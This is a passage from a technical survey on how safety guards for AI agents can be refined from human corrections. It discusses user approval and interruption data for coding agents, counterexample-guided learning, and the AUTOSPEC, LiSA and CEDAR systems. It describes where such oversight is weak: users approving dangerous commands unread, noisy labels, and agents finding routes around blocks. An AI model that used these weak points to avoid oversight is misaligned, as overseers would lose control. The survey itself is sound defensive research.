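Changes in how people supervise agents probably make corrections for missed hazards more common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same span of experience, interruptions rose from about 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. A user who has switched off approvals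 has no block to override and can only stop the agent after it has started, so any correction about danger is for a missed hazard.

### Objections that have nothing to do with danger

Human corrections are plentiful. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back on its output in 45.7 per cent.

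Logs of this kind rarely record whether the objection concerned safety. A language model sorted the pushback in SWE-chat into corrections, rejections and failure reports. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, counts a message as a rejection if the user reverts the agent's work or blocks a command. A message that stops the agent from wiping a disk therefore gets the same label as one that reverts a clumsy function.

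When researchers did ask about reasons, danger came well down the list. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-five per cent said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, 54 per cent because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and 51 per cent because it changed more than they had requested. Thirty-five per cent had done so because it was about to modify files it shouldn't touch, and 34 per cent because of a risky or destructive command. (These are shares of developers, who could pick several reasons, so they don't give the share of interventions that concern safety.)

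Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Users also interrupted because they already had enough help (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed the requirements (5 per cent). Danger does not appear as a separate reason, though some of the corrections presumably concerned it.

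SWE-chat provides weak, indirect evidence that users' objections do not mostly track danger. Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, against 0.12 when people wrote all of it, but users pushed back at about the same rate in both. The evidence is weak because the count covers only flaws that survived into the final code and leaves out those that were caught earlier. Still, Baumann and colleagues found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and keeps correcting how the agent gets there.

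Even an ideal overseer's stop would be ambiguous. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that proposes an action and a person who can switch it off. If the action is worth $U_a$ to the person and switching off is worth zero, a rational person lets the robot proceed exactly when $U_a>0$. A stop then shows that the person prefers no action to the proposed one, which is true both of deleting a contract and of pointlessly rewriting working code. If the person isn't rational, it doesn't show even that. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) similarly treats pushing a robot away or turning it off as a choice that gives evidence about what the person wants. That suits an agent learning someone's preferences in general, but a guard needs to determine more narrowly whether an action is unsafe.

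Mistaking a user's preference for a safety objection causes needless splits in the abstraction. Suppose a user stops the agent from deleting some build logs because they would rather compress them. If the guard records the deletion as unsafe, it will try to distinguish these logs from other harmless ones using a feature that has no bearing on safety. Separate buttons for "dangerous" and "not what I wanted" would prevent much of this confusion if people pressed the right one.

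### When nobody objects

Silence is even harder to interpret than an objection. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* notes that some people training an agent withhold feedback when the agent is right, and others when it is wrong. A learner that interprets the silence correctly can learn significantly faster. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) found that users give feedback in many different ways, while earlier algorithms had assumed that everyone gave it the same way.

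Those users were trying to teach, whereas a developer who clicks "approve" usually wants to get on with the work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. They reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they do object when there is something substantial to read. To test how carefully people check the prompts, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

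The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. But the survey by Wu and colleagues found similar behaviour. Sixty-four per cent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

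A rough calculation shows how little such an approval proves. Suppose people approve safe commands 97 per cent of the time and dangerous ones 86.4 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, one approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by

$$\frac{0.97}{0.864}\approx 1.12$$

while one rejection multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by $0.136/0.03\approx 4.5$. The two rates come from different groups of people, so the exact values mean little, but the asymmetry is probably real. An approval from someone who has opened the file and read it is much stronger evidence, and a log should keep the two apart.

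### Two verdicts that force a split

Even if a verdict really is about danger and the person has looked at the case, that verdict alone doesn't show that the categories are too coarse. Whatever the person decides about $c$, a rule over the existing cells can agree by giving all of $h(c)$ the same verdict. That may be a terrible rule, but nothing on record contradicts it.

Two verdicts can contradict every rule, as in the earlier case of a guard with the single category "deleting a file". For any two cases $c_1$ and $c_2$:

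$$h(c_1)=h(c_2)\ \text{ and }\ v(c_1)\neq v(c_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{every } G \text{ is wrong about } c_1 \text{ or } c_2$$

Conversely, if no cell contains opposite verdicts, a rule can fit the whole record by giving each reviewed cell the verdict its cases received and each unreviewed cell either verdict. A new distinction is therefore needed exactly when a cell contains opposite verdicts, provided the person would judge the same case the same way twice.

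A pair like this corresponds to states 9 and 7 in the twelve-state example, or to the deviating state and its witness in Vinzent and colleagues' method. One member of the pair can be an approval instead of a correction, if someone actually reviewed the case. A system that stores objections but discards approvals loses half of the evidence it needs for a split.

### Counterexamples to a rule

Until an opposite verdict turns up, a correction is evidence against the rule $G$ but not against the abstraction $h$. CEGIS handles this case, since its learner responds to a counterexample by proposing a new rule. The counterexamples come from an *oracle*, the term for whatever answers the learner's questions. CEGIS doesn't require the rule to err only on the side of caution, so a counterexample can be either a missed hazard or a false alarm. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses people's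 safe and unsafe labels in this way.

The theory behind such loops is older. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied learners that identify an unknown set by asking questions. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a given item belongs to the set. In an *equivalence query*, the learner asks whether a proposed set is the right one. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, an item that belongs to only one of the two sets. Angluin had introduced the term *minimally adequate* in 1987 for a teacher who can answer both kinds of query.

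Angluin illustrates this with the set of all pairs of poker hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query gives two particular hands. An equivalence query might propose the description "the first hand has two or three cards of equal value". A pair of twos against a pair of jacks refutes this, because the first hand fits the description but loses. A queen-high hand against a jack-high hand also refutes it, because the first hand wins but doesn't fit.

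For the guard, the unknown set is the set of unsafe deletions, and the guess is the set of deletions the guard blocks. A false alarm is a safe deletion in the guess, and a missed hazard is an unsafe deletion missing from the guess. Angluin also defines a *superset query*, which tests whether the guess contains everything in the unknown set. This is the same as testing whether the guard meets the over-approximation requirement above, and a missed hazard is a counterexample.

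Missed hazards can be very informative. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 files must be kept, and that every guess has to name a single file. Angluin proves that an unhelpful teacher can then force a learner to make 1,023 membership and equivalence queries. With a superset query, one wrong guess identifies the file, because that file is the only possible counterexample. With a real agent, though, the counterexample comes only when the agent is already trying to delete the file and somebody notices.

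Angluin thinks it reasonable to ask an expert to classify individual cases, but not to expect correct answers to equivalence queries. Nobody can read a rule that covers a hundred thousand files and certify that it is right about all of them. Angluin instead draws cases at random and has the expert classify each one. If the rule is wrong about at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss the error is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For an error rate of 5 per cent, 59 draws bring this chance below 5 per cent. A rule that passes may still be wrong about one deletion in a hundred, possibly including the deletion of the contract.

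*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) puts CEGIS and Angluin's queries into one framework, *oracle-guided inductive synthesis*. A learner and an oracle exchange questions and answers of agreed types, and the oracle can be a solver or, sometimes, a human user. The framework assumes that every answer is correct. It distinguishes between two kinds of query. In a *correctness query*, the oracle must either confirm that the proposed rule is correct or return a counterexample. In a *counterexample query*, the oracle returns a counterexample if it can find one, but finding none doesn't mean that the rule is correct. A person watching an agent can at best answer counterexample queries. CEGIS can run on such answers, but that doesn't guarantee that it will reach a correct rule.

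### Six deletions and three splits

The file-tidying agent makes a convenient worked example. Its guard now has two features, whether a file is in a project folder and whether it is more than 30 days old, which gives four cells. A person carefully reviews 12 proposed deletions. Six fall in the other three cells, with no conflict inside any of them. The remaining six are old project files:

| File | Type | Owner | Verdict |
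|---|---|---|---|
| build_log.txt | Text | Ana | Safe |
| test_results.csv | Spreadsheet | Ben | Safe |
| render_cache.tmp | Temporary | Ana | Safe |
| export_copy.csv | Spreadsheet | Ben | Safe |
| meeting_draft.docx | Document | Ana | Safe |
| contract_signed.pdf | PDF | Carla | Unsafe |

The record contains five false alarms and one justified block if the guard had been blocking this cell, or one missed hazard if it had been allowing it. Either way, the contract and any one of the other files have opposite verdicts, so the cell has to be split.

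The guard could block PDFs, files that belong to Carla, or files with "signed" in the name. Each rule fits all six cases, so the verdicts don't determine which one to use. If the agent then proposes to delete invoice_scan.pdf, which belongs to Ben, the first rule blocks the deletion and the other two allow it.

A case where the candidate rules disagree is also the best one to ask about. Jha and Seshia describe a *distinguishing input query*, in which the learner submits its examples and one rule that fits them, and the oracle returns another rule that fits and a case on which the two differ. A program can answer this query by searching the folder, so the person only has to classify one file. If they want to keep the invoice, only the rule about type remains. If they don't, asking about a signed letter of Ana's in an ordinary document format would decide between the rules about owner and name.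 Angluin warns that a system may struggle to invent complete, realistic cases, such as simulated X-rays of a tumour with the right features. The file agent has less difficulty because it can pick from existing files.

Two questions are enough only because the example considers three rules. If the guard's rule could instead decide separately for each combination of the three features (PDF or not, Carla's or not, "signed" in the name or not), there would be eight combinations to settle. The five safe files have none of the features and the contract has all three, so the record covers two combinations and leaves six open. So $2^6=64$ rules agree with the person so far, and singling one out would take six more verdicts. A preference for simple rules leaves fewer candidates, but it comes from the designer, and the person's corrections don't support it.

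A poor split does more harm here than in CEGAR. In CEGAR it only slows verification, because the tool recomputes the transitions of the new cells from the concrete model. The guard has no concrete model of danger, so it cannot recompute the labels of its new cells. If it splits by file type, it labels the cell "old project files other than PDFs" as "allow" based on five reviewed files, and the agent may then delete a signed lease saved as an ordinary document.

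The cautious alternative is to keep both new cells blocked and exempt only the files the person has cleared. If the person judged correctly, this adds no missed hazards, but it is nearly useless because those five files are gone and every new build log will set off another false alarm. To be useful, the guard has to allow files that nobody has reviewed.

### For and against the analogy

Corrections still do several things that CEGAR needs from its counterexamples. A pair of opposite verdicts, if both are right, is as conclusive about the abstraction as a replay. Corrections also concentrate refinement where the agent operates. Twenty yes-or-no features would give 1,048,576 cells, most of which will never matter. With corrections, nobody has to formally define an unsafe deletion beforehand, the step that Dantas and colleagues identified as the bottleneck.

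People can also give a reason, which a bare verdict lacks. A user who stops the agent and writes "keep anything with a signature" supplies a predicate as directly as the proof did in SLAM's lock example, so the guard may not have to choose among 64 rules. Anthropic found that users most often interrupt to give technical context or corrections, which suggests that such explanations are common, at least in coding. An explanation is a much better starting point than the six verdicts alone, though it isn't a proof, and the user may have forgotten about unsigned originals.

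These arguments support using corrections to decide where to split, but they give much less reason to rely on corrections to label the new cells. CEGAR tests a system against a property that people fixed in advance. When corrections guide the loop, people's verdicts are the only statement of the property, and they cover only reviewed cases, so there is nothing to check an unreviewed case against. CEGAR can stop because its search of the abstract model finds no violation, but a loop driven by corrections stops when people stop objecting, perhaps because the guard is right or because they no longer review its decisions.

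The guard and the agent also influence which cases people see. If the agent finds another way to finish its task after a block, nobody has a reason to override the block, and the false alarm never enters the record. Hazards that the guard misses also go unrecorded when supervision is light. Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities with how often the developers approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more autonomy went with less scrutiny, and the researchers found no sign that developers made up for it with other safeguards.

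## Systems that refine safety rules from human labels

In 2026, several groups built guards that change when someone labels a case as safe or unsafe. AUTOSPEC, the earlier example of CEGIS with human labels, edits logical rules. LiSA keeps written rules for a language model to consult, and CEDAR learns small automata that track what an agent has already done. Each system must decide when a category is too coarse and which distinction to add, but none has the exact replay that CEGAR uses to decide both.

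### Editing expert rules

Ma and colleagues' AUTOSPEC starts from rules that experts have written. The rules use a format that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) introduced in *AgentSpec*. Each rule consists of an event, conditions to check and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the user must confirm the transfer.

The conditions come from a fixed library of 16 to 24 predicates per domain, each a small program that tests one step of a run. One predicate tests whether a command is destructive, and another tests whether a robot is near a hazard such as a stove. AUTOSPEC also needs a set of recorded runs, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" as a whole, so the labeller doesn't have to say which step was dangerous. The rules classify a run as unsafe if any of them fires at any step.

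Ma and colleagues illustrate the loop with 10 unsafe runs, 15 safe ones and a single rule that blocks every network call. AUTOSPEC replays the runs and collects those where the rule and the label disagree. Nine are false alarms, where the rule is too broad and blocks safe scripts that use a package manager to fetch software. One is a missed hazard, where the rule is too narrow and allows a script that sends stolen credentials out through a separate program, which the network-call predicate doesn't detect.

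AUTOSPEC chooses predicates for the repair using *inductive logic programming*, which searches for a short logical formula that fits a set of examples. The solver looks for a combination of predicates that is true of the missed hazards and false of the false alarms. For the stolen credentials, it returns "reads credentials and contacts an external host". Either half alone would separate this script from the safe ones in the example, so a solver that always returned the shortest formula would return only one half. The longer formula is probably the better rule because many harmless scripts read credentials, although none of the safe scripts in the example do.

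The solver only nominates predicates. AUTOSPEC then turns them into changes to the rules with four edit operators:

| Operator | Change | Error it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AddConjunct | Require one more predicate to be true | False alarm |
| AddException | Require a predicate to be false | False alarm |
| Relax | Drop a condition | Missed hazard |
| AddDisjunct | Add a separate rule | Missed hazard |

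In the example, the first round adds an exception for package managers, and the second adds a separate rule for the stolen credentials. The agent's action is now blocked if

$$(\text{network call}\,\land\,\neg\,\text{package manager})\;\lor\;(\text{reads credentials}\,\land\,\text{external host})$$

The exception splits the cell "network call" in two, just as CEGAR would. Dropping a condition merges cells, so not every edit is strictly a refinement. Edits can only use predicates already in the library, which limits how finely AUTOSPEC can split cells.

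Each round produces many candidate edits. Some candidates combine several changes, because a change that catches a missed hazard may cause new false alarms that need their own repair. AUTOSPEC tests every candidate on all the labelled runs, including those the rules already classify correctly, and keeps the best one if it improves the score. Otherwise the loop stops. This is a *greedy* search, which takes the best available step each time and may miss a better set of rules that requires temporarily accepting a lower score.

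The score is mainly *F1*, a balance between precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe runs that raise an alarm). With $TP$ for correct alarms, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for missed hazards,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 gives false alarms and missed hazards the same weight in its denominator, which is questionable for a guard. In one experiment, the experts' rules raised 37 correct alarms and 31 false ones and missed one hazard, for an F1 of 0.698. An edit that removed all the false alarms but missed five more hazards would score 0.914, so AUTOSPEC would choose it over the experts' rules. CEGAR's splits never hide a real violation, so it never accepts more missed hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms.

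### How well the edited rules handle new cases

Ma and colleagues tested AUTOSPEC on 291 runs, 191 from coding agents and 100 from simulated household robots. The experts' rules raised many false alarms on the code runs. On the robot runs, they raised none but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. By editing these rules, AUTOSPEC increased F1 from 0.698 to 0.980 for code and from 0.493 to 0.933 for robots. The edited code rules raised two false alarms and missed no unsafe runs, while the edited robot rules raised four false alarms and missed three unsafe runs.

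Much of the gain came from choosing the right predicate. When Ma and colleagues replaced the logic solver with a simpler method that ranked predicates by how many counterexamples they covered, F1 on held-out code runs fell to 0.480, below that of the experts' unedited rules. The simpler method eliminated all 31 false alarms but missed 26 of 38 unsafe runs, while the unedited rules missed one. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to edits that fit the training runs too closely.

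The headline scores may overstate how well AUTOSPEC does on unfamiliar runs. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on held-out data, but the errors reported for robots cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, which leaves no unsafe runs for training. Both scores also match, to three decimal places, the scores that they report elsewhere for the runs used in learning. (For code, 38 unsafe runs and two false alarms would give an F1 of 0.974 instead of 0.980, a trivial difference, but another sign that the figures come from mixed sources.)

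A separate experiment used 70 per cent of the runs for training and the rest for testing, so it is a better guide to performance on new runs. F1 on the test runs was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The robot rules missed one unsafe run in nine, and one in five of their alarms was false, but that is still a large improvement on the experts' rules.

The labels are a weaker point. Ma and colleagues argue that users already produce such labels whenever they approve or reject an agent's actions, but they labelled the runs in their experiments by hand instead of using this kind of feedback. They don't report how many people did the labelling or how often the labellers agreed. The unsafe code runs came from a benchmark of risky programs, while the language model GPT-5.1-Codex wrote the safe ones, with instructions to imitate the unsafe categories without triggering security predicates. This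 probably made the two groups easier to separate, since AUTOSPEC builds its rules from such predicates. In ordinary work, a harmless command and a dangerous one may well trigger the same predicates.

Ma and colleagues also asked ten practitioners to compare AUTOSPEC's rules with the explanations of a language-model classifier that had learned from the same labels. On a five-point scale, the rules scored 4.97 against 3.45 for ease of understanding, 4.83 against 2.73 for ease of modification and 4.80 against 2.77 for trust. Participants preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons and called the rest ties. One participant objected that nobody could rule out that a small change to the classifier's prompt would unblock something else.

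These results support using rules that people can read. But the study did not compare the edited rules with the experts' originals, and participants saw the correct label for each run, so it doesn't show whether a practitioner could spot an edit that lets a new hazard through. Catching such edits would be the main reason to have a person review them.

### Narrow rules where similar cases disagree

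Predicates work well for questions such as whether a command deletes files. They are harder to write for privacy, where the same message may be fine between two colleagues and improper between two other people. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the guard's language model unchanged and gives it a memory of rules in plain language. Users report the guard's mistakes, and at the end of each day a stronger language model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules, each of which recommends "allow" or "refuse".

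One broad rule from LiSA's experiments allows people in confidential jobs to share general or public information. Such a rule lets a few reports influence many later decisions, but it can cover cases that need opposite answers. LiSA therefore converts the text of each reported case into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups cases whose numbers are close. If a group contains both labels, LiSA adds narrow rules for each label. One such group concerned telling someone that a friend had attended a public lecture. According to the narrow rules, the acceptable cases tended to involve public lectures and interfaith dialogue, while the unacceptable ones tended to involve fringe groups with radical beliefs.

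Kim and colleagues justify this choice with a formula for how much error a split can remove. Let $P(\text{cell})$ be the share of all cases that fall in a cell, and let $\eta$ be the share of cases in the cell that the guard should refuse. A guard that gives the whole cell one answer does best by choosing the more common correct answer, and it is then wrong about the rest. The most that splitting the cell can recover is therefore

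$$P(\text{cell})\times\min(\eta,\,1-\eta)$$

Suppose old project files make up 20 per cent of the deletions that the file-tidying agent proposes, and one in six of these deletions should be refused. The best single answer for this cell is "allow", which is wrong for about $0.20\times\tfrac16\approx 3.3$ per cent of all proposals. A perfect split would remove all of this error, and a poor one would remove less. If every file in the cell deserves the same answer, the formula gives zero, which agrees with the earlier argument that only opposite verdicts force a split. The formula also estimates how much error each split could remove.

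The formula gives equal weight to wrongly allowing a deletion and wrongly refusing one, as F1 does. LiSA also doesn't use the formula to decide where to split. It writes narrow rules for any group of similar cases with at least one report of each label, so a single wrong label can trigger a split. If each label is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others, a group of five reports that should all have the same label will contain both labels with probability $1-0.8^5-0.2^5\approx 0.67$.

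Wrong labels can also produce bad broad rules, and for these LiSA has a safeguard. It counts how many reports support a rule ($s$) and how many contradict it ($c$), and treats the rule's true accuracy as unknown. Before any evidence, every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After the evidence, the accuracy follows a *Beta distribution*, a standard curve for an uncertain proportion, with parameters $1+s$ and $1+c$. The guard may use the rule only if the point with 5 per cent of this distribution below it is at least 0.55:

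$$Q_{0.05}\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)\big)\ge 0.55$$

With no contradictions, the left side simplifies to $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$. One supporting report gives 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61, so the rule passes on the fifth. With one contradiction, the rule needs about seven supporting reports to pass. A gate based only on the share of correct reports would treat one out of one the same as fifty out of fifty.

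In practice the gate can be easier to pass than this suggests, because a new rule's starting counts come from the whole day's batch of reports, including those about other kinds of cases. If users report eight needless refusals and one wrong approval, every "allow" rule from that day starts with eight supporting reports and one contradiction, and passes at once. On the first day, the gate mostly measures whether reports of one kind of mistake outnumber reports of the other.

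Kim and colleagues don't put the narrow rules through the gate because they reason that it would suppress the disagreement these rules are meant to record. Instead, the guard's language model receives the counts for each narrow rule as input and determines whether the rule applies. Even a correct split doesn't determine the guard's answer, because the model can disregard it.

### What simulated users can show

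To test LiSA, Kim and colleagues simulated deployment on two privacy benchmarks and on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. For each privacy benchmark, the guard handled 50 cases a day for ten days. After each day, the simulation reported every mistake along with the correct label. The table gives the average of F1 for "allow" and F1 for "refuse" on separate test cases after the last day, averaged over the three benchmarks:

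| Method | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Synapse (stores past cases) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank (broad rules only) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Nearly all of LiSA's advantage with correct labels comes from the narrow rules. Without them its score falls to 0.931, slightly below that of ReasoningBank, an earlier system that Kim and colleagues adapted to this task. Removing the gate barely changes the score when the labels are correct (0.959), but lowers it from 0.917 to 0.854 when 20 per cent of them are flipped. ReasoningBank was the strongest alternative with correct labels but fell behind Synapse at the highest noise level, because a broad rule built on a wrong label affects many more later cases than a stored case does.

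The privacy benchmarks are built in a way that favours narrow rules. Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, started from earlier benchmarks that contained only improper disclosures. They used a language model to help create an acceptable version of each one by changing a few details, then checked the results by hand. In one pair, an insurance agent replying to a coworker on Slack shares clients' insurance information in the improper version and sales techniques and demographic trends in the acceptable one. Kim and colleagues kept related cases on the same side of the split between training and testing, so the guard couldn't simply remember the other version of a test case. Similar cases with opposite labels are presumably much more common in these benchmarks than in an ordinary inbox.

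The simulated noise also differs from human error. The guard receives reports only about its mistakes, so the correct label is always the opposite of its decision. Flipping that label produces a report that marks the decision as wrong but gives a label that agrees with it. A simple check could catch this contradiction, although LiSA has no such check. A real user may instead complain about a correct decision, perhaps because they confuse a preference with a safety concern. Such a complaint would look like any other report, and the simulation doesn't include any.

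People's errors also tend to cluster. In the privacy benchmark study by Yi and colleagues, the six authors labelled a sample of the cases and disagreed more about acceptable disclosures than about improper ones. This noise would affect "allow" rules more than "refuse" rules, and averaging over more reports might not remove it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reports from a live system may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong, and they present their results as evidence about the mechanism under controlled conditions.

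### Rules that depend on what came before

Some safety rules can't be checked one action at a time. Mining a diamond is harmless during the day but breaks the instruction "sleep at night" if night has fallen and the agent hasn't slept. A guard for this instruction has to group histories as well as actions. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) does this with *finite automata*, simple machines that read a sequence of events one at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept or reject the sequence. All the histories that lead to the same state form a cell, because the automaton treats them identically from then on.

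CEDAR's main test environment is the video game Minecraft, whose programming interface supplies exact facts such as the time of day. CEDAR first narrows an inventory of 1,429 events and actions to those relevant to an instruction. A learning algorithm then sends a language model Angluin's *membership queries*, such as whether a particular sequence of events complies with "sleep at night", and builds an automaton from the answers. For a skill such as mining diamonds, CEDAR tests the automaton by running it in the game. For a rule such as "sleep at night", a person can inspect the behaviour and supply a sequence that the automaton misclassifies.

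The counterexample can show that the automaton has merged two histories that should be separate. Suppose the automaton is in the same state after "night fell" as after "night fell, slept, morning came". If the next event is "mine", the first sequence breaks the rule and the second doesn't, so the two histories need different states. This is another case of opposite verdicts within one cell, but here they concern what may happen next. CEDAR searches the counterexample for a continuation that separates the merged histories, adds that continuation to its list of tests and rebuilds the automaton. If CEDAR finds no such continuation, it corrects the verdict and splits a state only if the same counterexample comes up again.

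The language model's answers are sometimes wrong, so a single disagreement doesn't justify a new state. If each answer is wrong with probability $\bar\eta$, two histories that belong together will still appear to disagree on a share of their continuations:

$$p_0=2\bar\eta(1-\bar\eta)$$

If the model mislabels 10 per cent of cases independently, its labels for two equivalent histories will differ 18 per cent of the time. CEDAR separates two histories only if their labels differ more often than this, by a margin that allows for the limited number of tests. But it treats a person's verdict as certain and lets it override the model's earlier answer. Chen and colleagues warn that a mistaken human counterexample can therefore teach the wrong rule.

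"Sleep at night" took eight human counterexamples to learn and ended with nine states, "mine only at night" took five and ended with five states, and "stay in the windswept forest" took four and ended with two. These numbers are small, but large for such short instructions, especially as a language model had already answered most of the questions. One of the paper's authors gave all the feedback, so the experiment can't show whether another person would have taught the same rules.

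Once CEDAR has an automaton for a skill and another for a rule, it combines them into one that accepts a sequence only if both do. This makes the agent obey the learned rule throughout the task, though that rule may still differ from what the user meant. In the main comparison, agents had to collect diamonds and sleep at night. CEDAR did both in all five runs. Voyager and CodeAct, two agents that write programs to carry out their plans, never did both in any run, even with an added check that told them to sleep after dark. The check ran only when a program finished, and some programs kept working past nightfall.

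Each condition had only five runs, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide. CEDAR's success rate could be as low as 48 per cent, and each alternative's could be as high as 52 per cent. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the difference. If CEDAR and one of the alternatives were equally good, and five of their ten runs succeeded, all five successes would be CEDAR's only once in 252 times.

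The comparison may not have been equal. Chen and colleagues say it used no human counterexamples, but the sleep rule they report for the combined diamond-and-sleep automaton has nine states, the same number as the one the author corrected eight times. If these are the same automaton, CEDAR had eight corrections that the other agents never received. The experiment would then show that an automaton can store corrections and apply them reliably, which is useful for a guard, but not that automata do better than programs when neither has human help.

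### The signed contract again

The three systems differ in what they split, what makes them split it and whose verdicts they used:

| System | What it splits | What triggers a split | Who judged the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOSPEC | Steps that the rules treat alike | An error in the labelled runs, if an edit raises the score | Annotators of unstated number |
| LiSA | Groups of similar reported cases | Both labels in one group | Benchmark labels in place of users |
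| CEDAR | Histories that lead to the same state | A continuation with opposite verdicts | A language model, corrected by one author |

None of these judges was a user correcting an agent while doing other work, so the experiments leave out the user habits described earlier, such as approving nearly every prompt or objecting to actions that are merely annoying. CEDAR comes closest because a person looked at behaviour and pointed out errors, but that person knew the system and was trying to teach it.

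The systems also keep different parts of the record, which matters in the example of the six old project files. Suppose the guard blocks the whole cell, and the person overrides the block for the five harmless files but agrees with it for the signed contract. AUTOSPEC would then have labels for all six files. If its library contained the right predicates, any of the three rules considered earlier (by type, owner or name) would raise F1 from 0.29 to 1. The rules would also tie on AUTOSPEC's other criteria: precision, the number of unresolved errors and the number of rules. AUTOSPEC would protect the contract, but its choice among the three rules would be arbitrary.

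LiSA would receive only the five overrides, because the guard made no mistake about the contract. All five are labeled "allow", so LiSA would have no mixed group from which to write a narrow rule. It could write a broad rule that allows the deletion of old project files, and with five supporting reports and no contradictions, the rule would narrowly pass the gate. The language model that writes the rule might use general knowledge to add an exception for contracts, but the reports would contain no evidence for one. If the guard then allowed the contract's deletion and someone reported it, LiSA would have a mixed group, but the contract would already be deleted.

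CEDAR would fill this gap by querying a language model about sequences that no person has reviewed. For a written instruction such as "keep signed documents", the model would probably answer correctly about most files, and the person would only have to correct the rest. However, the model and the person could be wrong in the same way, and Chen and colleagues point out that counterexamples help only if at least one of the two can recognise the error.

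A simpler remedy is to store confirmed blocks together with overrides. *SHE* (2026), another system that updates an agent's safety rules from records of its runs, keeps blocked and allowed cases together in one entry for each boundary, and its rules have a separate field for harmless exceptions. The contract and the build log would then be stored together, and a proposed rule that allowed both would contradict a stored case before the agent deleted anything. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that keeps adding protective tools as new risks appear. Guards that change more after release have a greater need for a record of the cases they already handle correctly, since every new rule can undo one of them.

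## When the needed distinction is not in the vocabulary

A guard can only split cells using the features it records. Suppose the file-tidying guard records a file's type, owner and age, and whether its name contains "signed". A person lets the agent delete one of Carla's old signed PDFs because the legal department has a copy. The next day they stop it from deleting another one that has no other copy. Both files have the same value on every feature, and no feature records whether other copies exist.

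The guard's *vocabulary* is its fixed set of features or predicates. Even the finest split this vocabulary allows puts the two files in the same cell, so no guard built from it can match both verdicts.

When a program verifier lacks a predicate it needs, interpolation can build one from the formulas that describe the program. A learner working from human corrections has no such formulas for what the person had in mind, so it has to detect that a feature is missing and then get it from the person or from a model that guesses what the person meant.

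### Corrections that no known objective explains

Exact ties like this one are rare, and people are inconsistent, so robotics researchers have looked for a statistical sign of a missing feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup across a table. The robot picks the path $x$ with the lowest cost $\theta^T\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ lists features such as distance from the table and $\theta$ gives their weights. Ordinary methods treat a push on the arm as evidence about the weights. But suppose someone pushes the arm to keep the cup upright, and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle. The push probably also changes the cup's height, so the robot learns a preference about height that the person doesn't have.

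For a full demonstration, in which the person guides the arm all the way, the model is

$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta^T\Phi(x)}}{\int e^{-\beta\,\theta^T\Phi(\bar x)}\,d\bar x}$$

$\beta$ measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the cost. At $\beta=0$ all paths are equally likely, as if the person moved the arm at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability concentrates on the lowest-cost paths. Earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with $\theta$, whose length they hold fixed because doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ would leave the path probabilities unchanged. If the features are adequate, the demonstration looks nearly optimal under some $\theta$, and a high $\beta$ fits. Otherwise the demonstration looks random under every $\theta$, and only low values of $\beta$ fit.

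Pushes call for a faster calculation. The robot works out the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have had the same effect on a known feature, and compares it with the actual push $u$:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

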